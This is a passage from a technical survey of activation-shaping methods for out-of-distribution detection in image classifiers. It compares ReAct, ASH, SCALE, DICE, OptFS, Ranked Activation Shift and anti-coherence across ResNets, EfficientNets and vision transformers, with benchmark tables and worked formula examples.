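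| SCALE with absolute ratio | 80.89% | 62.79% | 86.66% | 47.43% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.44% | 65.57% | 51.56% | 90.07% |

MSP scores about 79% on both MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B1. Applying SCALE improves the energy score's performance by 5.3 points on MobileNetV2 but reduces it by 15.8 points on EfficientNet-B1. Both networks use batch normalization, so batch normalization is not enough to make SCALE work.

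On EfficientNet-B1, as on a transformer, MSP also beats the largest logit, the largest logit beats the energy score, and the Mahalanobis distance beats all three. On MobileNetV2, by contrast, the Mahalanobis distance is close to chance. So layer normalization is not required for any of the patterns that EfficientNet-B1 shares with transformers.

The scaling ratio $r$ depends on the sum over all 1,280 units, so small negative values can lower it substantially, even though none is below −0.28. If the strongest units total 200 and the rest are zero, $r$ is 1. If 500 of those other units are −0.1 instead, the total falls to 150 and $r$ to 0.75.

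Using absolute values in SCALE's ratio raises its AUROC on EfficientNet-B1 by 30.1 points, the largest gain among the seven networks with negative activations that Kim and colleagues tested. AUROC improves on every OOD set, including iNaturalist, where it rises from 49.45% to 90.15%. The correction has no effect on MobileNetV2 or ResNet-50. Because it changes only how negative numbers affect the ratio and leaves normalization intact, the gain on EfficientNet-B1 is good evidence that the sign problem causes most of SCALE's performance loss on that network.

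Applying a ReLU before computing the ratio helps much less than taking absolute values, with an AUROC of 67.30%. This is surprising because negative values cannot be extreme on EfficientNet-B1, and Kim and colleagues recommend absolute values mainly to capture extremes on both sides of zero. They acknowledge that this network lacks the symmetric tails their argument relies on.

Negative activations reduce the total in the original ratio, count as zero with a ReLU, and increase the total with absolute values. AUROC rises across these three versions, from 50.79% to 67.30% to 80.89%. A possible reason is that ID images have more negative activation than OOD images, relative to their strongest units. Comparing the negative totals of the two groups would test this.

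ASH-S has an AUROC of 47.94% on EfficientNet-B1, close to chance, but only 20% to 27% on most layer-normalized networks. The difference fits the idea that pruning reverses rankings by deleting strongly negative evidence, because the lower limit of SiLU, EfficientNet-B1's activation function, leaves less of that evidence to delete.

### A second EfficientNet

Guglielmo and Masana tested the smaller EfficientNet-B0 and included DICE and the other versions of ASH. Their FPR95 counts OOD images as positive:

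| EfficientNet-B0 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.76% | 72.29% |
| ReAct | 84.27% | 49.01% |
| ASH-P | 63.24% | 80.79% |
| SCALE | 59.05% | 79.70% |
| ASH-S | 56.18% | 81.21% |
| ASH-B | 47.50% | 86.81% |
| DICE | 43.32% | 91.33% |

ReAct is again the only one of these methods that improves on the energy score, by 7.5 points here and 11.1 on EfficientNet-B1. This may be because SiLU has a lower limit, so activations can still be extreme in only one direction, as ReAct's single cap requires. SiLU's many small negative values distort a sum such as $r$ but do not affect a cap.

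The gain on EfficientNet-B1 is less useful than it looks. ReAct's AUROC is 1.8 points lower than MSP's, and FPR95 with ID images as positive improves only from 87.28% to 85.36%. On SSB-hard, ReAct lowers AUROC from 63.51% to 61.54%. But on MobileNetV2, ReAct beats MSP by 4.4 points.

DICE loses 33 points on EfficientNet-B0, more than any other method in the table, possibly because it ranks weights by their average contribution. Suppose a unit equals 3 for the 5% of images showing a particular kind of object and −0.2 for all others, so its average is −0.04. If a class that depends on the unit gives it a weight of 0.8, the average contribution is −0.032, and DICE would rank this weight near the bottom and delete it. With a ReLU, the unit would equal 0 for the other images, its average would be 0.15, and the contribution would be 0.12. Small negative values could therefore make DICE remove the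 weights that matter most for recognizing a class. This is a deduction from the formula, and checking which weights DICE deletes on EfficientNet would confirm or refute it.

### Different answers for capping and scaling

The results so far fill most of a two-by-two comparison:

| | Rectified activations | Some negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2: ReAct and SCALE both help | EfficientNet-B0 and B1: ReAct beats the energy score, SCALE does worse |
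| Per-input statistics | The group-normalized network, if it ends in a ReLU: ReAct helps (the test predates SCALE) | ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt: ReAct usually beats the energy score, SCALE often does worse |

Capping improves on the energy score in all four cells, at least on most networks. It works only if OOD images produce some excessive activations, and neither kind of normalization prevents that. Even layer normalization, which fixes the length of the vector before the learned scale and shift, allows one unit to be far larger than the rest. Batch normalization may still increase the benefit, because it also allows an image's activations to be strong overall. The smaller gain with group normalization is weak evidence of this. But weight normalization gives nearly the full gain without any activation statistics, so the cap does not depend on the stored mean and variance.

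For scaling, the results differ between the columns but hardly at all between the rows. The formula for $r$ suggests why. Layer normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and only the subtraction is a problem. For the vector (6, 2, 2, 2), with the first unit counted as strong, the ratio is 12/6 = 2. Dividing every entry by the standard deviation leaves the ratio at 2, because the numerator and denominator are divided by the same number. Subtracting the mean first makes the total zero, so the ratio is zero too. If a ReLU follows, as in a group-normalized ResNet, it removes the negative values and the ratio is at least 1 again. Normalization therefore disrupts SCALE mainly by introducing negative values that no later operation removes.

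An important weakness of the comparison is that EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2 also differ in size, block design and training. The contrast between DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 shows that training alone can change which methods work. Using the absolute ratio avoids this problem for SCALE because it changes one step of the calculation on a fixed network. ASH and DICE have no equally direct test on EfficientNet.

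A cleaner experiment would train four versions of the same ResNet, combining batch or group normalization with ReLU or SiLU as the last nonlinearity, with everything else fixed. If SCALE depends on the sign of the activations, it should help on the group-normalized ResNet with ReLU and fail on the batch-normalized one with SiLU. If it depends on batch normalization instead, these results should be reversed.

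## Do the gains hold on every batch-normalized network?

The gains do not hold on every batch-normalized network. ResNet-18 is smaller than ResNet-50 but ends the same way, with batch normalization, a ReLU and average pooling, so its penultimate activations cannot be negative. Yet on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ASH-S and SCALE do much worse than the plain energy score. Even on ResNet-50, ReAct can make detection worse when the network is trained with a different recipe.

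### Results on four OpenOOD benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 has four main benchmarks. The ImageNet benchmark uses a ResNet-50, and the other three use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana compared the shaping methods on all four, averaging results over three separately trained copies of each ResNet-18. They computed FPR95 with OOD images as the positive class.

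| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-200, AUROC | ImageNet-200, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.00% | 48.24% | 80.15% | 56.26% | 87.51% | 45.01% |
| ReAct | 89.31% | 51.12% | 80.52% | 54.93% | 88.13% | 42.10% |
| DICE | 82.27% | 57.85% | 79.80% | 56.82% | 87.19% | 46.66% |
| ASH-P | 89.47% | 52.55% | 80.34% | 55.77% | 88.02% | 43.44% |
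| ASH-B | 77.50% | 81.48% | 79.79% | 61.29% | 89.24% | 42.48% |
| ASH-S | 82.90% | 77.47% | 81.52% | 54.29% | 90.51% | 38.15% |
| SCALE | 85.18% | 71.77% | 81.29% | 54.60% | 90.29% | 38.89% |

On CIFAR-10, every shaping method does worse than the energy score. SCALE lowers AUROC on all six OOD sets, by between 2.8 points (Places365) and 6.9 points (SVHN). MSP has an FPR95 of 37.21%, about half of SCALE's.

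ASH-S and SCALE help on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, though less than on ImageNet. SCALE adds 1.1 points of AUROC on CIFAR-100, 2.8 on ImageNet-200 and 6.4 on ImageNet. Most of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from SVHN and Textures, and on Tiny ImageNet SCALE is slightly worse than the energy score. On ImageNet-200, SCALE gains at least 2 points on each of the five OOD sets.

SCALE's results improve from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, as the number of classes rises from 10 to 100, 200 and 1,000. The images and OOD sets also change, and so does the network between 200 and 1,000 classes, so these four results can't show that the number of classes causes the improvement.

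ASH also helps in a harder version of the task, which counts altered images of known classes as ID alongside the ordinary ones. Here, ASH raises the energy score's AUROC from 58.96% to 67.18% on ImageNet-200 and from 66.67% to 76.25% on ImageNet. ReAct raises it by 1.9 and 7.0 points, respectively, but its 60.86% on ImageNet-200 is slightly below MSP's 61.41%.

### A second test on CIFAR

Kim and colleagues also found the reversal on CIFAR-10. They tested a single ResNet-18 for each dataset and counted ID images as positive for FPR95:

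| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.51% | 51.72% | 77.95% | 80.53% |
| Largest logit | 89.55% | 40.74% | 79.46% | 79.41% |
| Energy | 89.64% | 40.38% | 79.48% | 78.91% |
| ReAct | 89.32% | 43.44% | 79.56% | 78.93% |
| ASH-S | 85.23% | 45.04% | 80.87% | 75.46% |
| SCALE | 86.21% | 44.13% | 80.64% | 76.17% |

The changes in AUROC are similar in the two papers. On CIFAR-10, SCALE loses 3.4 points here and 4.8 in Guglielmo and Masana's test. On CIFAR-100, it gains 1.2 points here and 1.1 in their test.

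On CIFAR-10, SCALE raises FPR95 by fewer than 4 points with ID images as positive, but by more than 23 with OOD images as positive. When OOD images are positive, the highest-scoring ones set the threshold, so SCALE seems to worsen detection mainly by giving a small share of OOD images very high scores. It has less effect on how the lowest-scoring ID images compare with typical OOD images.

Kim and colleagues chose each setting on validation images that included OOD data, so poor tuning does not explain the reversal. On CIFAR-10, the search selected the mildest setting available for all three methods (the 99th percentile for ReAct's cap and the 65th for ASH-S and SCALE). Lowering the percentile enough to disable SCALE would make it rank images almost as the largest logit does, raising its AUROC from 86.21% to about 89.6%.

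### SCALE's assumption fails in three of the four benchmarks

SCALE's proposition assumes that the ratio of mean to standard deviation, $\mu/\sigma$, is higher for ID activations than for OOD activations, but Guglielmo and Masana found this to be false on three of the four benchmarks.

They also measured the consequence directly. For each percentile $p$, they computed

$$\Gamma(p) = \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}} - \frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}},$$

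the difference between the shares of total activation that the strongest units hold in OOD and ID images. SCALE needs $\Gamma$ to be positive, which means that OOD activation is more concentrated and ID images get the larger $r$. Where the condition on $\mu/\sigma$ fails, $\Gamma$ is negative at most percentiles.

The SCALE paper's measurements show that the condition holds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the three failing benchmarks must be CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which all use a ResNet-18.

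Guglielmo and Masana's ranked activation profiles, which average the sorted activations of many images, support this identification. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, OOD images have weaker activations than ID images at the top ranks and stronger ones at the low ranks, the reverse of the pattern they found on ImageNet.

In the earlier ten-unit example, this amounts to swapping the two images' activation patterns. On a CIFAR-10 network, an ID image would be more like (8, 2, 0, …, 0) and an OOD image more like (4, 3, 1, 0, …, 0). SCALE would then multiply the ID logits by 2.72 and the OOD logits by 3.14.

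Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the profile depends more on the network than on the dataset, because the three benchmarks with the same pattern all use a ResNet-18. But they didn't test a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet or a ResNet-50 trained on one of the smaller datasets, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the network from that of the dataset. Training a ResNet-18 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be a simple test. If its OOD images had stronger top activations than its ID images, the suggestion would be wrong.

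### The assumption does not predict the results

Guglielmo and Masana conclude that pruning separates ID from OOD images better than scaling does in the three failing benchmarks, over a broad range of percentiles. This follows from the SCALE paper's theory, in which scaling helps and pruning hurts when the condition holds, and both effects reverse when it fails. Their own results for pure pruning (ASH-P) and pure scaling (SCALE) allow a direct check:

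| Benchmark | Condition on $\mu/\sigma$ | ASH-P minus energy, AUROC | SCALE minus energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fails | −0.5 | −4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | fails | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | fails | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet | holds | +1.4 | +6.4 |

The theory predicts the right direction in four of these eight cases, which is no better than chance. It correctly predicts that scaling hurts performance on CIFAR-10 and helps on ImageNet, and that pruning helps a little on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. But scaling also helps on those two datasets, and by more than pruning does. Pruning helps most on ImageNet, the only benchmark where the theory predicts it should hurt. The theory also predicts that pruning and scaling should have opposite effects, but both hurt performance on CIFAR-10 and help on the other three benchmarks.

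One possible explanation is the choice of percentile. Guglielmo and Masana found $\Gamma$ negative at most but not all percentiles, and they report each method at its best setting. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, they might have selected a percentile where $\Gamma$ is positive or close to zero. A value close to zero would explain why SCALE does no harm, but would not by itself explain a gain of 2.8 points.

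SCALE also beats the largest logit, by 81.29% to 80.14% on CIFAR-100 and by 90.29% to 87.83% on ImageNet-200, so enlarging the logits alone does not explain the gain either. The differences in $r$ between images must therefore contain useful information, even though the averages appear to differ in the wrong direction.

This is possible because the theory compares group averages, while AUROC depends on how $r$ and the logit combine in each image. Suppose a test has two ID images and one OOD image:

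| Image | Largest logit | $r$ | Largest logit after SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, strong match to its class | 20 | 1.6 | 99.1 |
| ID, weak match to its class | 8 | 2.6 | 107.7 |
| OOD | 10 | 2.2 | 90.3 |

The average $r$ of the ID images is 2.1, lower than the OOD image's 2.2. The OOD image ranks above one of the two ID images before scaling and below both afterward. SCALE helps because the ID image with the weak logit has the largest $r$, which makes up for its low starting score.

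Something similar could happen on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 if ID images that don't strongly match any class also spread their activation over more units. Plotting $r$ against the logarithm of the largest logit for each image would test this and show whether the relationship differs on CIFAR-10, where SCALE fails.

### Averages mislead for capping too

On the three ResNet-18 benchmarks, ReAct loses only 0.7 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and gains 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet-200. These results also seem to conflict with the profiles. If ID images have the stronger top activations, a cap should lower ID scores more than OOD scores, so ReAct should fail on all three benchmarks.

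A variation on Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift, helps to explain why. On CIFAR-10, they lowered every activation above the average ID activation at its rank and left the others alone. The mean energy score of ID images fell from 9.09 to 8.47, while that of OOD images fell only from 5.96 to 5.87. The gap between the means narrowed from 3.13 to 2.60, but AUROC rose by 1.5 points.

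AUROC could rise even though the gap between the groups shrank, because the scores within each group also became less spread out. The standard deviation fell from 1.51 to 1.05 for ID images and from 1.69 to 1.42 for OOD images. The ID standard deviation fell by a larger percentage than the gap did. The theories behind ReAct and SCALE both predict the effect on average activations, so they don't explain this part of the benefit.

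### Conflicting results on DenseNet-101

ASH-S does much better in older CIFAR-10 tests on a DenseNet-101, where it lowers the energy score's average FPR95 from 26.55% to 15.05%. DenseNet-101 also combines batch normalization with rectified activations. The older tests used a different set of OOD images, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because ASH-S lowers AUROC on all six OOD sets with a ResNet-18, including two that the older tests also used, SVHN (by 10 points) and Places365. The effect of ASH-S on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to depend on the network, even when both networks have the properties that are supposed to make it work.

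Published results for ReAct conflict even on the same network. Sun and Li's DICE paper reports an FPR95 of 26.45% on DenseNet-101 with CIFAR-10, while another table reports 82.00%. The lower value is almost identical to the energy score's 26.55%, as a very mild cap would produce. This is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' search, which selected the mildest cap for CIFAR-10.

The higher value most likely comes from a cap that is too low for the network. On ResNet-50, a cap at the 65th percentile was already worse than no cap. The same numerical cap can also clip little on one network and a lot on another, because the typical size of the activations differs. Different OOD sets or the opposite definition of FPR95 could widen the gap. But on a ResNet-18 with a tuned cap, ReAct stays within about 3 points of the energy score under both definitions.

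### The same ResNet-50 with different training

Comparisons between ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-101 change the architecture and often the dataset too. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, held both fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints trained on ImageNet with different recipes and tested post-hoc detectors on eight OOD sets. The checkpoints all share the same batch normalization and final ReLU.

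As newer recipes raise accuracy above the original recipe's 76.19%, the AUROC of SCALE and ReAct drops markedly. It hardly changes for some other detectors, including GRAM, which uses information from the network's earlier layers. Default settings chosen for the original recipe are unlikely to explain the drop, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the shaping methods on validation data containing both ID and OOD images.

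The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* examines four of the checkpoints more closely. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with stronger image alterations, a running average of the weights, and label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class to slightly below 100%.

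| Training recipe | ID accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct | ReAct minus largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% | −13.9 |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% | −17.2 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% | −12.4 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% | +11.0 |

The largest-logit results are for iNaturalist. The ReAct results appear to be as well, since Guglielmo and Masana, treating OOD images as the positive class, report nearly the same values for the original ResNet-50 on that dataset (30.61% and 16.72%).

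Krumpl and colleagues present the rise in ReAct's FPR95 as a loss of its ability to separate ID from OOD images. The comparison with the largest logit supports this only for TorchVision 2, where ReAct detects OOD images less well than the largest logit alone. With MixUp and CutMix, ReAct's lead over the largest logit is about as large as with the original recipe, and its FPR95 rises because the logits themselves separate the images less well. The architecture is the same in all four cases, so a change in training alone can make capping activations worsen detection instead of improving it.

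With TorchVision 2, the penultimate activation vector is also, on average, about a third as long as under the original recipe, and its total variance is about a quarter as large. Activations below 0.001 are roughly a hundred times as common. The difference between ID and OOD activations that ReAct relies on also changes progressively from the original recipe to TorchVision 2.

Many near-zero activations could also explain SCALE's decline. If more than 85% of an image's activations are exactly zero, the units above the 85th percentile hold all of its activation, so $r$ is 1. If most images are like this, $r$ cannot distinguish them. The supplement gives the frequency of near-zero activations only relative to TorchVision 2, so it does not show whether they are common enough to have this effect.

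### Predicting which detectors will work

Measurements of the trained network might determine which detector works if architecture alone does not. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this idea on the convolutional networks VGG-13 and ResNet-18 and on vision transformers. They criticize ReAct and ASH for applying one fixed rule regardless of class or architecture.

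They measured neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to map all images of a class to nearly the same penultimate-layer vector, aligned with the weights for that class. Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar degrees of collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the training method. They then trained a model on VGG-13 results to recommend detectors from these measurements alone. On ResNet-18, its recommendations came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single detector did.

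Their metrics differ from AUROC because they also count the classifier's errors on ID images. A detector ranks all inputs by confidence and accepts those above a threshold. An accepted input is a failure if it is OOD or if it is an ID image that the classifier mislabeled. AURC averages the failure rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds. AUGRC also averages over thresholds, but it divides the number of accepted failures by the number of all inputs. If a detector accepts five of ten inputs and one of the five is a failure, the failure rate at that threshold is 20% for AURC and 10% for AUGRC.

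A shaping method can therefore improve AUROC but do worse on these metrics if it gives high scores to ID images that the network misclassifies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the predicted probabilities detected such misclassifications best on both convolutional networks and transformers.

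## Can activation shaping be made to work across architectures?

Activation shaping can largely be made to work across architectures. Several methods published since 2024 avoid the reversed rankings of ASH and the losses of SCALE, and two of them, OptFS and anti-coherence, beat MSP on every transformer in the published comparisons. Their lead over MSP is modest on the six layer-normalized networks that Kim and colleagues tested, averaging 2.5 points of AUROC for OptFS and 3.0 for anti-coherence, compared with 6.4 and 9.4 on ResNet-50.

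### OptFS learns a multiplier for each range of values

Zhao and colleagues wanted to replace hand-written rules, such as ReAct's cap, with a rule learned from data. Their method, OptFS, gives every range of activation values its own multiplier:

1. Collect the penultimate activations of ID training images.
2. Divide the values between the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles into $K = 100$ intervals of equal width.
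3. For each image, add up what the activations in each interval contribute to the largest logit.
4. Average these totals over all images and convert them into multipliers.

At test time, OptFS multiplies each activation by the multiplier for its interval and sets activations outside the range to zero.

Write $I_k(z)$ for the total contribution of interval $k$ to the largest logit, and $\theta_k$ for the interval's multiplier. If shaping does not change the predicted class, and ignoring the bias, the new largest logit is $\sum_k \theta_k I_k(z)$. Zhao and colleagues look for the multipliers that push the average ID and OOD logits furthest apart:

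$$\max_{\theta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[I_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[I_k]\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{K} .$$

The constraint rules out widening the gap by multiplying everything by a large number, which would not improve detection. The best $\theta$ under this constraint points in the same direction as the vector of differences.

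A user normally has no OOD images, so OptFS drops the OOD term. The solution is then

$$\theta_k = \sqrt{K}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[I_k]}{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[I] \rVert} .$$

For example, if three intervals contribute 1, 4 and 2 on average, their multipliers are 0.38, 1.51 and 0.76.

### How OptFS recovers ReAct's shape

ReAct can also be described as multiplying each activation $z$ by $\min(z, c)/z$, where $c$ is the cap. The multiplier is 1 up to the cap and $c/z$ above it, so with a cap of 1, an activation of 4 is multiplied by 0.25. Zhao and colleagues computed the best multipliers for ResNet-50 with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data, and found that ReAct's curve approximates them. VRA, which also removes small activations, approximates them too, but the best multipliers for small activations are negative, while VRA's are zero. Computing the multipliers from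 ID data alone gives a similar curve.

The formula may explain why the curve falls at large values even without OOD data. It uses each range's total contribution, which depends partly on how many activations the range contains, and very large activations are rare. But Kim and colleagues describe this step as an average over the activations in a range. An average would not penalize values for being rare, so an implementation that follows their wording could learn a different curve.

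On a transformer, the same formula can keep the negative activations that ASH removes. OptFS gives strongly negative activations a positive multiplier if they usually support the predicted class. Activations near zero contribute little, whatever their weights, so they tend to get small multipliers.

### When is it safe to ignore OOD data?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the OOD term matters little because its vector of average contributions either points in nearly the same direction as the ID vector or is much shorter. For example, if it were half the ID vector, subtracting it would halve every entry of the ID vector and leave the multipliers unchanged.

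They measured the length ratio and the cosine between the ID and OOD vectors for eight OOD sets on ResNet-50. The angle between the multipliers learned with and without OOD data, calculated from these figures, is about 11° to 20° for seven of the sets, and on these the two versions differ by less than 0.4 points of AUROC. The exception is ImageNet-O, whose images fool a ResNet-50. Its OOD vector is 91% as long as the ID vector and has a cosine of 0.99 with it, so subtracting it from the ID vector leaves a short vector about 50° away from the ID vector. On this set, AUROC falls from 70.19% with OOD data to 59.33% without it.

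The approximation is therefore good for easy and moderately difficult OOD images and poor for images that the network treats almost like familiar ones.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, OptFS with the energy score averages 82.66% AUROC on ViT-B/16, compared with 77.40% for MSP and 76.86% for ReAct. It also beats MSP on the larger ViT and both Swins, but trails it on the two MLP-Mixers by 4.4 and 1.8 points. On ResNet-50 it averages 88.56%, slightly below ASH-S at 90.25%.

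On ResNet-50, ten or fewer intervals give most of the benefit. With a single interval, every activation inside the range keeps its value, and the most extreme 0.2% become zero. Even this gives a large improvement over the energy score.

### Ranked Activation Shift keeps only the order

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), which Guglielmo and Masana introduced, avoids the question of which values to trust by giving every image the same set of values. It has a setup step and a test step:

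1. Sort the activations of each ID image from largest to smallest, and average the sorted lists position by position. The result is a reference profile $\mu$.
2. For a test image, replace its largest activation with $\mu_1$, its second largest with $\mu_2$, and so on. Each value stays at the unit where the original activation was.

The network then computes its logits and energy score as usual. Suppose two ID images have the sorted activations (5, 2, 1, −1, −4) and (3, 2, 1, −1, −2). The reference profile is (4, 2, 1, −1, −3). A test image with the activations (1, −6, 9, 2, 0) changes as follows:

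| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1 | −6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Rank | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After RAS | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Downward shifts only | 1 | −6 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Upward shifts only | 1 | −3 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

If the predicted class has the weights (1, −1, 1, 0, 0), RAS lowers this image's logit from 16 to 8. RAS changes an ID image's activations from (2, −3, 5, 1, −1) to (2, −3, 4, 1, −1). Its logit for the same class falls only from 10 to 9, so the ID image now has the higher logit.

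The published pseudocode for RAS sorts the reference values in ascending order and the test activations in descending order. Followed literally, it would give the strongest unit the lowest value, so an implementation should sort both lists in the same direction.

After RAS, every image's activations have the same total, length and concentration. Two images' activations can differ only in which units hold which ranks. Cancellation in the scaling ratio $r$ therefore can't affect RAS, and strongly negative activations stay strongly negative. But RAS discards any information about an image contained in the sizes of its activations. This may be why its AUROC on ResNet-50, where $r$ is informative, is 86.55%, compared with 90.42% for SCALE.

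RAS has no setting to tune. It needs ID images to build the reference profile, but these can be unlabeled and unseen in training, and a small number is enough to improve on the energy score. Guglielmo and Masana also tried a separate profile for each class, which did not help. Sorting adds about 6% to the running time, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 76.17% to 76.04%.

### Are upward shifts useful too?

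ReAct only lowers activations, on the theory that OOD images produce excessive ones. Guglielmo and Masana tested the two directions separately. One version of RAS only lowers activations that exceed the reference value at their rank, and the other only raises those that fall short of it. These are the average changes relative to the plain energy score:

| Change in AUROC, in points | Downward only | Upward only | Both |
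|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

On ImageNet, raising weak activations helps slightly more than lowering strong ones, which a theory based only on excessive activations would not predict. Full RAS, which does both, is best on every benchmark except CIFAR-10, where lowering strong activations alone is 1.3 points better. On that benchmark, full RAS lowers AUROC by 3.0 points for SVHN and 2.0 for MNIST.

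On ImageNet, full RAS helps by reducing the spread of energy scores within the ID and OOD groups, as the downward shifts do on CIFAR-10. It narrows the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores from 4.85 to 4.39, but it also cuts the standard deviation from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID scores and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD scores.

All four networks in this ablation have rectified activations, so the results don't show which direction matters on a ViT, where lowering a negative activation makes it more extreme.

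Guglielmo and Masana report that RAS outperforms the other shaping methods in every setting of their main comparison except ResNet-50. This holds for FPR95 with OOD images as the positive class. By AUROC, ReAct is also slightly better than RAS on EfficientNet-B0, and ASH-S and SCALE are better on ImageNet-200.

On transformers, scores that leave the activations unchanged are stronger baselines. RAS has an AUROC of 81.48% on ViT-B/16 and 82.33% on Swin-T, about the same as MSP (81.03% and 82.48%). GEN, which combines the probabilities of the top-ranked classes, reaches 85.33% and 86.17%. RAS lowers FPR95 by about 8 points relative to MSP on both networks, but GEN lowers it further.

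### Anti-coherence penalizes conflicting evidence

Kim and colleagues start from SCALE with the absolute-value correction, which measures concentration properly when activations are negative but ignores how the activations relate to the predicted class. They add this information by splitting the largest logit into the contributions that raise it and those that lower it. With $w_i$ for the weights of the predicted class,

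$$C_p = \sum_{i:\,w_i z_i > 0} w_i z_i, \qquad C_n = \sum_{i:\,w_i z_i < 0} |w_i z_i| ,$$

so the largest logit, without its bias, is $C_p - C_n$. Anti-coherence is the share of all contributions, by size, that oppose the predicted class:

$$A(z) = \frac{C_n}{C_p + C_n} .$$

The method subtracts a multiple of this share from the corrected ratio and scales the activations by the exponential of the result:

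$$r_{\text{anti}} = r_{\text{abs}} - \lambda A(z), \qquad \bar z = e^{r_{\text{anti}}}\, z .$$

In the earlier ten-unit example with negative activations, all of the ID image's contributions support its class, so $A = 0$. The OOD image has supporting contributions of 14 and opposing contributions of 5, so $A = 5/19 \approx 0.26$. Its largest logit is 9 before scaling and 50.6 after scaling with the absolute ratio. With $\lambda = 3$, anti-coherence reduces the scaled logit to 23.0. The ID image's scaled logit stays at 157.3.

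When the largest logit is positive and the bias is zero, $A$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The exponential can still turn small differences in $A$ into large differences in the factor. With $\lambda = 12$, an image whose $A$ is 0.05 higher gets a factor about 45% smaller.

Because $A$ tends to be higher for OOD images, the penalty lowers their scores more. Adding it to the corrected version of SCALE changed Kim and colleagues' results as follows, with ID images as positive for FPR95:

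| | AUROC, absolute ratio | AUROC, anti-coherence | Change in AUROC | Change in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.24% | 90.65% | +0.41 | −0.32 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.66% | 87.27% | +0.61 | −1.33 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 80.89% | 82.52% | +1.63 | −5.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.59% | 82.92% | +1.33 | +2.08 |
| Swin-B | 77.51% | 83.29% | +5.78 | −7.64 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.05% | 85.06% | +4.01 | −5.72 |
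| ConvNeXt-B | 81.45% | 86.32% | +4.87 | −6.75 |
| DeiT3-B | 80.49% | 83.44% | +2.95 | −5.32 |
| BEiTv2-B | 81.17% | 86.00% | +4.83 | −3.32 |

The gain is largest on the Swin models, ConvNeXt-B and BEiTv2-B. It is also useful on DeiT3-B, where the absolute-value correction alone did not improve AUROC. On ViT-B/16, AUROC rises by 1.3 points but FPR95 gets worse.

Kim and colleagues describe the method as requiring no training data, and computing the score does use only the test image and the final weights. But the percentile and $\lambda$ need tuning, and they chose both on validation images that included OOD data. The best $\lambda$ ranged from 3 on ResNet-50 to 12, the highest value they tried, on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, SwinV2-B and ConvNeXt-B. On networks with many negative activations, AUROC changes only gradually at high values of $\lambda$. On EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2, too high a value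 reduces AUROC, especially on Textures.

With $\lambda = 12$, the penalty may contribute more to the result than the scaling ratio does. Combining $A$ with the largest logit, without $r_{\text{abs}}$, would show how much the result still depends on activation concentration.

### Other ways to scale or clip

Logit scaling (LTS) is the method for which Djurisic and colleagues introduced the ReLU correction. It multiplies the logits by the square of the corrected ratio, instead of multiplying the activations by its exponential:

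$$S_{\text{LTS}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\,r_{\text{ReLU}}^2 f_k(x)} .$$

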